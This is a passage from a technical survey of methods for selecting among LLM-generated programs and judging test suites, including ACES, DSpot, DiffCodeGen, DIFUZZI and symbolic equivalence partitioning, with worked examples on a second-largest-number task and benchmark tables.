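| `f([3,1,2]) = 2` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| `f([-1,-5,-3]) = -3` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/6 |
| `f([3,1,3]) = 3` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3/4 |
| `f([5,4]) = 5` | 0 | 1/2 | -1/2 | 0 |

Every program passes the first test, so there are no pairs to compare and ACES drops it.

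To evaluate the informative test on `[3,1,3]`, ACES sets it aside and counts passes on the second, third and fifth tests. The sorting, heap and `set` versions each pass two of these, and `xs[-2]` passes one. Only the sorting and heap versions pass the `[3,1,3]` test. Each of them ties with the `set` version on the other tests and beats `xs[-2]`, which gives (1/2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1)/4 = 3/4.

Only `xs[-2]` passes the misleading test `f([5,4]) = 5`. That program fails the other three tests, so it loses every comparison and the result is 0.

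ACES obtained these values without knowing which programs are correct. They are related to the unknown $\delta_j$ by an identity that Sun and colleagues prove:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{LOO-AUC}_j]-\tfrac12=\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{p_j(1-p_j)}\left(A^{(-j)}-\tfrac12\right)\delta_j.$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of programs that are correct, and $p_j$ is the share that pass test $j$. $A^{(-j)}$ is the probability that the remaining tests rank a random correct program above a random incorrect one, again counting a tie as half.

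The proof considers a random program that passes test $j$ and a random one that fails it. If both are correct or both incorrect, comparing them on the other tests should give 1/2 on average. The passing program ranks higher with probability $A^{(-j)}$ if only it is correct, and with probability $1-A^{(-j)}$ if only the failing program is correct. Let $K$ be the fraction at the start of the identity's right-hand side. By Bayes' rule, only the passing program is correct with probability $K\alpha_j(1-\beta_j)$, and only the failing program is correct with probability $K\beta_j(1-\alpha_j)$. Subtracting the second probability from the first cancels the $\alpha_j\beta_j$ terms and leaves $K\delta_j$.

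Multiplying this by $A^{(-j)}-\tfrac12$ gives the identity. As long as the other tests rank programs better than chance, a test's leave-one-out AUC should be above 1/2 if the test is informative and below 1/2 if it is misleading.

The simpler version of the method, ACES-C, gives each test the weight

$$w_j=\max\left(0,\ \text{LOO-AUC}_j-\tfrac12\right)p_j(1-p_j).$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ cancels the same expression in the identity, and the maximum removes tests that appear misleading. In the example, the three informative tests each get a weight of 1/16 and the misleading test gets 0. The sorting and heap versions rank first, followed by the version with `set` and then `xs[-2]`.

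The test on `[3,1,3]` gets no extra weight, even though its $\delta$ is twice that of either of the other two informative tests. Leaving it out makes the ranking by the remaining tests worse, which lowers its own result. With hundreds of tests, leaving one out should make little difference.

The other version, ACES-O, starts with equal weights and adjusts them repeatedly. Tests that agree with the ranking gain weight, which changes the ranking. A test that first appeared misleading can therefore regain weight later. Sun and colleagues constructed an example with six informative tests and four strongly misleading ones. Counting passes ranked a correct program above an incorrect one with probability 0.60. ACES-C raised this to 0.77 and ACES-O to 1.

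### Results with GPT-3.5-Turbo

For their main experiments, Sun and colleagues used existing programs and tests from GPT-3.5-Turbo, with about 200 programs and 500 tests per problem. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with one submission. HumanEval+ has the same 164 problems as HumanEval but stricter tests for deciding which programs are correct. MBPP has 427 problems here.

| Method | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | MBPP |
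|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | 68.4 | 58.8 | 66.8 |
| MBR-exec | 73.0 | 62.1 | 70.8 |
| CodeT | 78.0 | 67.9 | 71.9 |
| Counting passed tests | 80.5 | 69.5 | 68.6 |
| ACES-C | 82.9 | 71.3 | 71.2 |
| ACES-O | 84.2 | 74.4 | 72.4 |

ACES-O does best on all three benchmarks. It solves six more problems than counting passed tests does on HumanEval, and eight more on HumanEval+. On MBPP, it solves only two more than CodeT, and ACES-C solves three fewer than CodeT. Sun and colleagues used slightly different settings for ACES-O on different benchmarks. They report that results vary by up to two percentage points across a wide range of settings, which is more than ACES-O's lead over CodeT on MBPP.

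ACES-C is better at recognising good tests than bad ones. It gave a positive value to at least 94.8 percent of the informative tests. But on HumanEval, 18.8 percent of all tests were misleading, and ACES-C gave a positive value to about half of them (9.5 percent of all tests). On MBPP, 26.3 percent were misleading, and about two thirds of those received a positive value (17.3 percent of all tests). Most of these errors involved tests with $\delta$ close to zero, which do little harm to the ranking, but a positive value is still weak evidence that a particular test is sound.

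GPT-3.5-Turbo dates from 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. Sun and colleagues also tried three open models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder in two sizes and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. With the larger Qwen model, ACES-O solved only two more HumanEval problems than counting did, because there was little room for improvement.

On LeetCodeDataset, a harder benchmark, the results were less consistent. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a single sample solved 20.7 percent of problems, and choosing by the number of passed tests lowered this to 17.1 percent. ACES-C raised it to 25.0 percent, but ACES-O reached only 19.7 percent. With the larger Qwen model, ACES-O did worse than choosing by the number of passed tests.

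Newer models still write many wrong tests. When Taherkhani and colleagues had GPT-5-Mini write complete tests in one step, 39 percent were invalid on one benchmark and 30 percent on the other. Whether ACES can identify such tests depends on what mistakes they contain and whether the programs make the same mistakes.

### How the estimate can fail

The identity assumes that, once we know whether a program is correct, its results on different tests are independent. Sun and colleagues consider this assumption standard when a model generates programs and tests separately. But separate generation doesn't guarantee independence, because programs with the same bug tend to fail the same tests.

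In the running example, half of the incorrect programs pass the test on `[3,1,2]`, and half pass the one on `[-1,-5,-3]`. Half also pass both, rather than the quarter expected if the results were independent, because the version with `set` passes both tests and `xs[-2]` fails both. The two tests check for the same missing sort but count as two votes, and fifty such tests would count as fifty votes.

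This also explains why the identity doesn't exactly match the result for the misleading test. The identity gives a leave-one-out AUC of 1/6, but the result was 0. The calculation assumes that two incorrect programs tie on average, whereas `xs[-2]` fails more of the other tests than the version with `set` does.

ACES-C also needs tests that are informative on average. The mean $\delta$ of $m$ tests must exceed $2\sqrt{\ln 2/m}$, which is about 0.07 for 500 tests. Individual tests can be misleading as long as the average is high enough. Among problems that had both correct and incorrect programs, Sun and colleagues found that the condition held for 83 percent on HumanEval, 82 percent on HumanEval+ and 71 percent on MBPP. They needed the benchmarks' own tests to identify the correct programs, so someone who has only the pass matrix can't check the condition.

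If most tests share the programs' mistake, the method can rate every wrong test as good and every correct test as bad. Suppose only distinct values count, so `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` is correct and `sorted(xs)[-2]` is wrong. The pool contains several programs of each kind, and there are eight tests with a repeated maximum. Six of the tests wrongly expect duplicates to count, and the other two are correct.

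When ACES sets aside one of the six wrong tests, the programs that pass it also pass the other five, while those that fail it pass only the two correct tests, so the leave-one-out AUC is 1. When it sets aside a correct test, the programs that pass it pass only one other test, while those that fail it pass six, so the AUC is 0. ACES-C therefore gives all the weight to the wrong tests. ACES-O starts from the same equal weights and also shifts weight toward the wrong tests.

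$A^{(-j)}$ is now below 1/2 in the identity, which reverses the sign. If duplicates were supposed to count, the pass matrix would have been the same and the weights would have been right. No method that uses only the pass matrix, including CodeT, can distinguish these two situations.

On 52 MBPP problems, the tests had a mean $\delta$ of zero or less. ACES-O solved 16 of these problems and ACES-C solved 9. No method solved more than one of the 14 problems with the most misleading tests.

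### A test that is missing

ACES drops every test that all programs pass or all fail. This doesn't affect the ranking, since such a test adds the same amount to every program's score. But the test can still be useful to a checker. If `xs[-2]` were not among the four programs, the other three would all pass `f([3,1,2]) = 2` and ACES would discard it, even though it is the test that catches a missing sort.

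Discriminative power therefore depends on which wrong programs are in the pool. Many similar, easily detected bugs can make a weak test suite look strong. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough* (2025) uses wrong programs to evaluate generated tests. On 100 problems, one method of generating tests scored nearly 100 percent against the full collection of wrong programs, but just over 50 percent against a smaller selection chosen so that no program's pattern of failures could be derived from the others'.

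ACES would drop the entire suite if given only a checker's accepted pool. It can help decide which tests from a large generated set to trust, but it can't show whether the tests a pool has already passed were sufficient.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) separates three reasons why choosing among generated programs fails. The model may not have produced a correct program, the tests may not distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones, or the selection rule may use the test results badly. ACES addresses only the third problem. On BigCodeBench, a benchmark of practical Python tasks, Galanti and colleagues found that selection with model-written tests was limited mainly by the tests' failure to distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones.

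Better weights can't fix this, because a program's score is a weighted sum of the entries in its row. Without the test on `[3,1,3]`, the version with `set` has the same row as the sorting and heap versions, so all three get the same score under any weights. To tell them apart, someone has to find a new input with a repeated maximum.

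## DSpot and DiffCodeGen search by mutating inputs

The checker's own tests are a good place to start looking for an input on which accepted programs disagree. Each test contains an input that someone considered valid, and a small change to it often gives another valid input. *DSpot* (Baudry, Allier and colleagues, 2015) describes a Java tool that uses this approach. The tool takes a test suite and several variants of a program that all pass the suite, then searches for differences in their behaviour.

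Baudry and colleagues wanted such differences for N-version programming, in which several versions of a program run side by side and a disagreement signals a fault. Versions that always behave alike are useless for this. The same search also finds behaviour that a test suite does not specify.

### DSpot changes the tests that every variant passes

DSpot makes many copies of each test, with one change per copy. It replaces a number $i$ with $i+1$, $i-1$, $2i$ or $i/2$, flips a true or false value, and adds, removes or replaces a character in a string. It also deletes or repeats single statements. About 10 percent of the new tests can't run, for example because they remove an item from a list after DSpot has deleted the line that added it.

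In the second-largest-number task, changing one number in the input of the test `f([1,2,3]) = 2` would be enough to make some of the programs disagree. Doubling the 2 in the list gives `[1,4,3]`, on which `xs[-2]` returns 4 and the other three programs return 3. Adding 1 to the 2 instead gives `[1,3,3]`, on which the version with `set` returns 1 and the others return 3. Together, the two lists separate five of the six pairs of programs.

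The expected output may be wrong for the changed input, so DSpot removes the tests' assertions and records what the program does. A Java object can hold data that the original test didn't check, so besides return values, DSpot reads the object's public fields and calls the methods that report its state. Baudry and colleagues call these fields and methods observation points.

Some observed values, such as thread identifiers, change even when the same program runs the same test twice, and others, such as file paths, differ between operating systems. To avoid reporting differences between a program and itself, DSpot runs the new tests 30 times on each of three machines and drops every observation point whose value varies. It dropped 54,313 observation points for a class that handles files and none for two collection classes.

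Baudry and colleagues tried DSpot on 472 variants of seven classes from open-source Java projects. They made the variants by deleting, inserting or replacing statements. All 472 passed the existing tests, which executed 81 to 99 percent of each class's statements. DSpot distinguished every variant from its original. An earlier technique that changes only numbers and adds no observation points distinguished 161.

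The perfect score doesn't measure how often DSpot would find an unknown difference. Baudry and colleagues picked the variants by hand because they knew each behaved differently from its original, and they acknowledge a bias towards their own technique.

New inputs alone distinguished 444 variants, new observation points alone distinguished 164, and at least 23 variants required both. New inputs alone distinguished none of the three variants of a class in Google's Guava library, while new observation points distinguished all three. The Guava tests already ran inputs that separated the variants, but their assertions didn't check the values that differed.

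Baudry and colleagues examined three randomly chosen pairs, and not every difference was a mistake. In one pair, the variant only formatted its JSON text differently, which the specification did not rule out. In another, the variant raised an exception on an invalid file name that the original handled. The third difference came from a decoder branch that a programmer's comment described as probably unreachable. DSpot reached it by removing one character from a string.

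### Coverage guidance and rare branches

DSpot makes one change per test, so it can miss a difference that appears only after several specific changes. A fuzzer generates thousands of inputs, often by mutating earlier ones, so changes can accumulate. Coverage-guided fuzzers choose which inputs to mutate further based on which parts of the code each input executes.

The documentation for *libFuzzer*, a fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, gives the example of a program that crashes only if its input begins with `HI!`. The program checks for the `H`, then the `I`, then the `!`, moving on only when a check passes. A random three-byte input passes all three checks about once in 16.8 million tries ($256^3$).

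A coverage-guided fuzzer saves any input that executes new code. The first input that begins with `H` reaches the second check, so the fuzzer saves it and mutates it. One of its mutants eventually begins with `HI` and reaches the third check. If every mutation replaces one of the three bytes at random, and the fuzzer always mutates its latest saved input, each step takes 768 tries on average, and the whole search takes about 2,300.

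Coverage guidance works here because each correct byte leads to new code. It doesn't help with `sorted(xs)[-2]`, which executes the same line on every valid list. The fuzzer may well generate `[3,3,1]`, but it wouldn't save that input because it covers no new code.

### How DiffCodeGen chooses a program

DiffCodeGen, built by He and colleagues, chooses among candidate programs without tests. It first generates 18 candidates for a task, usually by sampling the model repeatedly on the same prompt with some randomness. It can instead use beam search, which keeps the 18 most probable partial programs as the model generates them, or give the model 18 rewordings of the prompt.

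DiffCodeGen then picks one candidate to fuzz for a minute. With repeated sampling, it picks at random. For a complete program that reads text, the fuzzer AFL++ feeds mutated bytes to the program directly. For a Python function, DiffCodeGen uses the Python fuzzer Atheris and needs a fuzz driver, which is short code that turns the fuzzer's raw bytes into arguments of the right type.

A driver for the second-largest-number task could use the first byte to set the list's length and the rest as the list's numbers. If the length is 2 plus the remainder after dividing the first byte by 9, the bytes 1, 3, 3, 1 become `[3,3,1]`. Changing the first byte to 0 gives `[3,3]`. The length is always at least 2, so no bytes can produce the invalid list `[5]`.

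DiffCodeGen uses GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, to write its drivers, and 91.9 to 96.6 percent of them worked, depending on the setting. When a driver fails, DiffCodeGen returns the candidate it had picked for fuzzing. One driver works for a whole fuzzing run, so the number of model calls doesn't grow with the number of inputs. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, points out that counting only the tests a model writes would miss this reuse.

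DiffCodeGen next runs all 18 candidates on the inputs the fuzzer saved. It measures the distance between two programs as the share of these inputs on which their results differ, excluding inputs that either program couldn't process. It then groups the programs by repeatedly merging the two clusters with the smallest average distance until two clusters remain. It returns the medoid of the larger cluster, which is the program with the smallest total distance to the others in that cluster.

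Suppose the saved inputs are `[1,2,3]`, `[3,1,2]`, `[3,3,1]` and `[5,2,4]`. The sorting and heap versions agree on all four, so their distance is 0. The version with `set` differs from those two only on `[3,3,1]`, a distance of 1/4. `xs[-2]` differs from the sorting and heap versions on two inputs, a distance of 1/2. DiffCodeGen puts the sorting, heap and `set` versions in one cluster and `xs[-2]` in the other, then returns the sorting or heap version.

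### What fuzzing one candidate misses

The fuzzer saves inputs that reach new branches in the one candidate it is running. Suppose another candidate wrongly treats a leading -1 as a sign of missing data and returns -1, but otherwise returns `sorted(xs)[-2]`. On `[-1,5,3]` it returns -1 instead of 3. If the fuzzer ran this candidate, it would save the first list that begins with -1, because that list reaches a new branch. If it ran the plain sorting version, it would give such a list no priority, and DiffCodeGen might never run the two programs on a list that begins with -1.

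He et al. argue that the choice of candidate shouldn't matter much, because all the candidates come from the same description and should mean the same thing. They did not test this. The argument is also odd, since the system exists because some candidates are wrong, and wrong candidates may contain branches that correct ones lack.

Earlier work on security software suggests that the choice can matter a lot. In *NEZHA*, Petsios, Tang and colleagues compared six libraries that check the certificates of secure websites. They counted distinct combinations of error codes in which one library accepted a certificate and another rejected it. NEZHA, which monitors all six libraries, found 3.5 times as many differences per input as fuzzing only OpenSSL with libFuzzer, and 6 times as many as doing so with AFL.

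Combining the coverage of all six libraries recovered much of this loss, finding 400 differences compared with 521 for NEZHA's best method. Petsios and colleagues explain the remaining gap with two functions that check a version number. The first accepts 2, 4 and 6, and the second accepts only 4 and 6, so they disagree only on 2.

Suppose a fuzzer has already tried 7, which both functions reject as odd, and 0, which both reject as out of range. It now tries 1, which the first function rejects as odd and the second as out of range. Neither function executes any new code, so a coverage-guided fuzzer discards the input, even though adding 1 to it would give 2. NEZHA keeps it because this combination of results is new.

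The same rule could guide a search among candidate programs, but if the programs return numbers, almost every list would give a new combination of numbers and the fuzzer would save nearly everything. Recording which programs agree with each other, rather than what they return, would avoid this.

Another solution is to fuzz every candidate, but this takes more computing time. The first set of problems that He and colleagues used has 511 tasks, so fuzzing one candidate per task for a minute takes about 8.5 hours of computing, and fuzzing 18 candidates per task for a minute each takes about 153 hours. Even spread perfectly over the 128 threads of their machine, those 153 hours would take 72 minutes. Their runs with repeated sampling took 22 and 47 minutes in total, which fits fuzzing one candidate per task, although one sentence in their description mentions fuzzing each candidate. Anyone judging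 a checker would only have to fuzz the accepted programs, and could fuzz each one for a few seconds instead of a minute.

### DiffCodeGen's accuracy and cost

He and colleagues tested DiffCodeGen on two separate sets of problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks. They used models from four families: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder. With repeated sampling, DiffCodeGen improved on a single answer in every case, by 2.7 to 13.5 percentage points on the first set and 1.5 to 5.7 on the second. The score of the strongest model they tried, GPT-5-nano, rose from 88.5 to 91.2 percent on the first set and from 82.5 to 87.1 percent on the second.

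The table shows the percentage of problems solved by DiffCodeGen and two other methods of choosing among 18 candidate programs. Majority voting has the model write tests and picks the program that agrees best on them. SkyCoder, a version of the S* system without access to example tests, asks the model for inputs and compares programs in pairs.

| Model | Single answer | Majority voting | SkyCoder | DiffCodeGen |
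|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 7.0 | 11.0 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 7.0 | 25.9 | 22.6 | 26.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 37.5 | 35.6 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 50.8 | 46.1 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 45.5 | 44.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 47.7 | 54.4 |

DiffCodeGen does best on six of the seven models, but its lead over majority voting on the 3B model is only 0.3 points. These comparisons come from single runs. When He and colleagues repeated the second set three times with three other models, the results with repeated sampling varied by less than one point.

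With GPT-4.1-nano, DiffCodeGen's accuracy rose from 47.4 percent with one sample to 51.9 with four, 53.8 with eight and 54.4 with eighteen. It solved 54.4 percent of the problems when it divided the programs into two clusters, and 53.4 percent with a single cluster, where it returns the program closest to all the others. The difference is about five of the 511 problems, so clustering added little.

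In another test, He and colleagues gave the candidates' recorded inputs and outputs to GPT-4.1-mini and asked it to score each program. For programs from GPT-4.1-nano, scoring solved 50.9 percent of the second set and clustering solved 46.4 percent. For programs from two stronger models, scoring did no better than clustering. The experiments don't show how much the fuzzing contributes, because none of them compared its inputs with random ones or varied the fuzzing time.

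DiffCodeGen's main advantage is that it uses less time and fewer tokens. With the 7B Qwen model running locally, it took 47 minutes, compared with 2.7 hours for majority voting. He and colleagues call this one-fifth of the time, but it is 29 percent. With GPT-4o mini, it took 22 minutes, compared with 9.9 hours for SkyCoder. On the Qwen model, it used 1.1 million input tokens, compared with 6.9 million for majority voting and 27.2 million for SkyCoder. The 18 rewordings eliminate most of this saving because the model has to process 18 different prompts.

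### From choosing a program to judging a test suite

DiffCodeGen's accuracy is how often it picks a correct program from everything the model wrote. This accuracy doesn't directly measure a test suite's discrimination, because no test suite filtered the candidates first. To judge a suite, one would keep only the programs it accepts, run them on the fuzzed inputs and look for any pair with a distance above zero.

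The clusters can't replace this comparison, because DiffCodeGen always merges programs until two clusters are left, however many behaviours there are. In the example above, the version with `set` shares a cluster with the sorting and heap versions even though it disagrees with them on `[3,3,1]`.

The average distance also doesn't show how often accepted pairs disagree on ordinary inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer saves inputs because they reach new code, so a branch that one user in a million would trigger can count as much as one that everybody uses. The saved inputs are suitable for finding false acceptances, but estimating the disagreement rate requires a separate sample from a stated distribution.

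*A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026) provides direct evidence about test suites. Refactoring means rewriting a program without changing what it does. Dristi and Dwyer asked six models to simplify or speed up reference programs from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS, then compared each rewritten program with its original on 1,000 or 2,000 fuzzed inputs. Of the 3,538 programs that ran without timeouts or compilation errors, 933 behaved differently from the original, and 202 of those passed all of the benchmark's tests.

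The tests therefore missed 21.7 percent of the changed programs. If every rewritten program without a detected difference passed its tests, the 202 missed programs make up about 7 percent of the accepted pool. The miss rate hardly depended on the number of tests. It was 21.7 percent on MBPP, with three per problem, and 22.4 percent on APPS, with about 21 tests per problem.

Dristi and Dwyer had a trusted original for every task, so they could also catch changes that all the accepted programs shared. Comparing those programs only with each other would miss such changes.

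### Keeping fuzzed inputs valid

All of this requires valid inputs, but a fuzzer generates raw bytes without accounting for the task's constraints. The refactoring study used constraints that GPT-4 inferred and people checked. A later tool by the same researchers, *DIFUZZI* (Dristi and Dwyer, 2026), automates this step.

DIFUZZI compares a candidate with a reference program. It gives a language model the reference, at least one example input and, if available, a description of the task. It then asks the model for a generator that turns bytes into valid inputs. For binary search, which requires a sorted list, the model wrote a generator that produces sorted lists of distinct integers. The generator also varies the target, sometimes picking a number from the list and sometimes an unrelated one.

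DIFUZZI then makes three checks before fuzzing:

1. The generator must compile and contain the required function.
2. It must turn each of 100 random byte sequences into an input without an exception or timeout.
3. The reference program must finish normally on each of those inputs within the time limit.

If a check fails, the model receives the errors and tries again. After three failed attempts, DIFUZZI drops the task. If the checks pass, it fuzzes the reference and the candidate together, using coverage from both so that a branch found only in the candidate can guide the search. It excludes the generator's code from the coverage because new paths there give no information about either program.

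In an evaluation on 500 pairs of programs, only 8 of about 459,000 generated inputs made the reference fail. But whether the reference finishes normally is a weak test of whether an input is valid. The invalid list `[5]` would pass if the heap version were the reference. If the reference were the version that uses `set`, the model might change the generator to exclude the valid list `[3,3]`. Without a trusted reference, it isn't clear which program to use for this test.

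A generator can also be too narrow. One that produces only lists of distinct numbers would pass all three checks for the second-largest-number task but could never produce `[3,3,1]`. High coverage wouldn't reveal this gap either.

*Synthesizing Performance Constraints for Evaluating and Improving Code Efficiency* (2025) describes a separate validator, a program that a model writes to accept or reject each generated input. The model has to rewrite the validator if it rejects any of the benchmark's existing tests, which are known to be valid. This catches validators that are too strict, but a validator that accepts everything would pass, so there is a second check. It resembles the one for CodeContests but requires only 95 percent of the known correct solutions to agree on an input.

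Someone judging a checker without a reference solution could use the first check, with the inputs from the checker's own tests as the valid examples. The second check needs programs known to be correct. The accepted programs can't replace them, because requiring those to agree would discard the inputs the search is meant to find.

Even with valid inputs, a fuzzer can miss differences. DIFUZZI detected every single-edit mutant that the benchmarks' tests could tell from the reference, but only 92 percent of the separately written programs that those tests could tell apart. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) notes that after a search finds no bugs, statistics can bound the chance that the next input reveals one. For example, if two programs agree on 1,000 independent random inputs, we can be 95 percent confident that they differ on less than about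 0.3 percent of the inputs that the generator produces. The bound doesn't cover inputs that the generator can't produce, such as `[3,3,1]` if it produces only lists of distinct numbers.

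## Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning asks a solver for a distinguishing input

A fuzzer tries inputs until it finds one on which two programs give different outputs. A constraint solver can derive such an input from the programs' code, and for simple programs it can sometimes prove that none exists. Program synthesis researchers used solvers this way more than a decade before anyone applied them to programs written by language models.

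### A second program that fits the same examples

*Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis* (Jha, Gulwani and colleagues, 2010) builds short programs without loops from a library of components such as additions and bit shifts. One use is deobfuscating malware, or replacing deliberately confusing code with a short program that does the same thing. There is no specification, but running the obfuscated program on any input gives the correct output.

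*Sciduction* (2012) describes the method. It starts with one or more random inputs and their correct outputs, then repeats three steps:

1. The solver finds a program that fits all the examples so far.
2. The solver looks for a second program that also fits them, and an input on which the two programs differ.
3. If the solver finds both, the method runs the obfuscated program on that input and adds the result to the examples. If no such second program exists, the method returns the first program.

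One of the obfuscated programs hid a multiplication by 45 inside a loop with several flags. If the first random input is 0, multiplying by 5 and multiplying by 45 both fit, because both return 0. They give different results on the input 1, where the obfuscated program returns 45, so multiplying by 5 is ruled out. In less than half a second, the method replaced the loop with four lines that take the input $y$ and compute $4y+y=5y$ and then $8\cdot 5y+5y=45y$.

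Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, call the second step a distinguishing input query. They treat a program as the set of its input-output pairs. Given a set of examples $X$, a program $c$ that fits them, and the set $\mathcal C$ of all programs under consideration, the query is whether

$$\exists c'\in\mathcal C:\quad X\subseteq c'\ \text{ and }\ c'\neq c.$$

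If the answer is no, every program in $\mathcal C$ that fits the examples behaves like $c$ on every input. A correct program fits the examples, so if $\mathcal C$ contains one, $c$ must be correct. The examples then determine the program's behaviour, though not its code. In the second-largest-number task, the sorting version and the heap version could both fit the examples.

This conclusion holds only within $\mathcal C$. Suppose only distinct values count, and $\mathcal C$ contains the sorting version, the heap version and `xs[-2]`, but not the version with `set`. The examples `[1,2,3]` → 2 and `[3,1,2]` → 2 rule out `xs[-2]`. The other two agree on every valid list, so the method stops and returns a wrong program without trying a list with duplicates. *Sciduction* acknowledges that this can happen when the library lacks the right components. Samanta's lecture slides, *Constraint-based Search,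 Part II*, show a separate validation step after the solver finds no second program.

A set of examples is a simple checker, and the query determines whether it accepts two programs that behave differently. Because the solver searches all programs that can be built from the components, the result doesn't depend on which programs someone generated. Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning (SEP) lacks this advantage because it compares only programs that a language model has already written, but these can be ordinary Python programs with loops.

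### How symbolic execution finds an input

Ordinary execution runs a program on a particular list, such as `[3,1,2]`. Symbolic execution runs it on unknowns, such as `[a,b,c]`, and records what must be true of them for the program to take each branch. The requirements along one route through the program form that route's path condition. Forge's *symbolic execution* traces the technique to the 1970s.

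An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about numbers, strings or lists and looks for values that make it true. It may find some, prove that none exist, or run out of time.

For example, a solver can compare `sorted(xs)[-2]` and `xs[-2]` on the list `[a,b,c]`. `xs[-2]` always returns $b$. If $a\leq b\leq c$, the sorting version also returns $b$. A difference would require $b\neq b$, which is impossible, so the programs agree on all of the infinitely many lists that satisfy this condition. If $b<a\leq c$, the sorting version returns $a$. A difference requires only $a\neq b$, and the solver might return $a=1$, $b=0$, $c=1$. On `[1,0,1]`, the sorting version returns 1 and `xs[-2]` returns 0.

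Symbolic execution also easily handles the program that crashes only if its input begins with `HI!`. The path condition specifies each of the three bytes, so the solver finds a crashing input in one step. A coverage-guided fuzzer needed about 2,300 tries.

The main difficulty is the number of paths. A loop that makes one yes-or-no decision about each of 13 numbers can have $2^{13}=8{,}192$ paths, and each may need its own call to the solver, so tools limit how long they search.

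CrossHair is an open-source tool that does this for Python. CrossHair and Such's *A little about how CrossHair works* (2020) explains that the tool repeatedly calls a function with special objects in place of normal arguments. These objects behave differently on each call so that the function follows different paths. CrossHair uses the SMT solver Z3 to work out which paths are possible.

CrossHair has a command that compares two functions. Its documentation, *The Details*, gives an example of two functions that both appear to remove the item at position `i` from a list. Given the list `[9, 0]` and position -1, one leaves the list unchanged and the other turns it into `[9, 9, 0]`. Position -1 normally means the last item in Python, so if negative positions are valid, the right result is `[9]` and both functions are wrong.

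### How SEP groups programs

Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, use CrossHair to choose among candidate programs. SEP first runs each candidate on the public examples in the task description and discards any that crash or give a wrong output. To compare two of the remaining programs, $p_i$ and $p_j$, it searches for an input $x$ that satisfies

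$$C(x)\land PC(x)\land\bigl(EO_i(x)\neq EO_j(x)\bigr).$$

Here $C(x)$ means that $x$ meets the task's input constraints, and $PC(x)$ is the path condition. $EO_i(x)$ is the execution outcome of $p_i$, which includes its return value, any exception it raises and any changes it makes to its input.

The execution outcome therefore covers more than the output. A program that calls `xs.sort()` and returns `xs[-2]` gives the same answers as `sorted(xs)[-2]`, but it also reorders the caller's list. If only the answer matters, both programs are correct, but SEP can still put them in different groups. Someone judging a checker would have to ignore such differences.

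SEP takes the constraints from the task description when they appear in a separate block. For the second-largest-number task, a constraint that the list has at least two numbers would rule out `[5]`. SEP gives the constraints to Z3 as assumptions instead of adding `assert` statements to the programs, because each `assert` would create another branch for CrossHair to explore. SEP may miss constraints that the description only implies, so it can still separate two correct programs on an invalid input.

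Each search runs for at most 15 seconds, with at most $\sqrt{15}$ (about 3.87) seconds on any one path. If CrossHair finds no difference in that time, SEP treats the programs as equivalent.

To save time, SEP compares each new program only with the first program in each group, which serves as the group's representative. It starts with the largest group and adds the new program to the first group where CrossHair finds no difference. If CrossHair finds a difference from every representative, the program starts a new group. At the end, SEP returns the representative of the largest group.

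### Ten programs that pass the public examples

Cho and colleagues illustrate this with a LiveCodeBench problem called maximum-strength-of-a-group. The task is to find the largest product of one or more numbers from a list of 1 to 13 numbers, each from -9 to 9. All ten programs, f1 to f10, pass the public examples.

SEP starts a group with f1 and compares f2 with it. CrossHair finds the list `[0, 0, -1]`, on which f1 returns 0 and f2 returns 1. The right answer is 0, because any product that includes a 0 is 0 and the only other choice is -1 by itself. So f2 is wrong, possibly because it started with a product of 1 and then chose no numbers.

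Programs f3 and f4 also differ from every earlier representative, so each starts its own group. CrossHair finds no difference between f1 and any of the remaining six programs, which leaves groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1. SEP needs 12 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take 45.

For each pair among f1, f2, f3 and f4, CrossHair found an input that separates the two programs. Assuming the programs differ in what they return, no two of them can both be correct, because the task has a single answer. So at least three of the ten programs are wrong even though they passed the public examples. Cho and colleagues print only the input that separates f1 from f2, so a reader can confirm by hand only that at least one of those two is wrong.

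Of the 45 pairs, $\binom72=21$ are within the group of seven, and SEP has separated the other 24, or 53 percent of the total. It compared only six of these 24 directly. The other 18 each pair f2, f3 or f4 with one of the six programs that joined f1, and SEP assumes that those six behave like f1.

Even if that assumption is wrong, at least 24 of the 45 pairs must have a distinguishing input. The six direct comparisons prove that the ten programs have at least four different behaviours. The number of matching pairs is then highest when seven programs share one behaviour and the other three each have their own, which gives 21 matching pairs.

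The benchmark's full tests accepted all seven programs in the largest group. If those seven programs are correct, f2, f3 and f4 are wrong, and the public examples accepted exactly three wrong programs.

### What the filter and the constraints contribute

Cho and colleagues tested SEP with seven open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. They used all 164 HumanEval+ problems but only 438 of the 1,055 in LiveCodeBench, because most of the others require programs that read raw text instead of taking arguments. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with ten samples per problem, averaged across the models.

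| Method | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 75.4 | 56.5 |
| CodeT | 79.3 | 61.1 |
| SEP without the example filter | 78.1 | 60.7 |
| SEP | 82.6 | 64.7 |
| Perfect choice among the ten | 87.3 | 70.4 |

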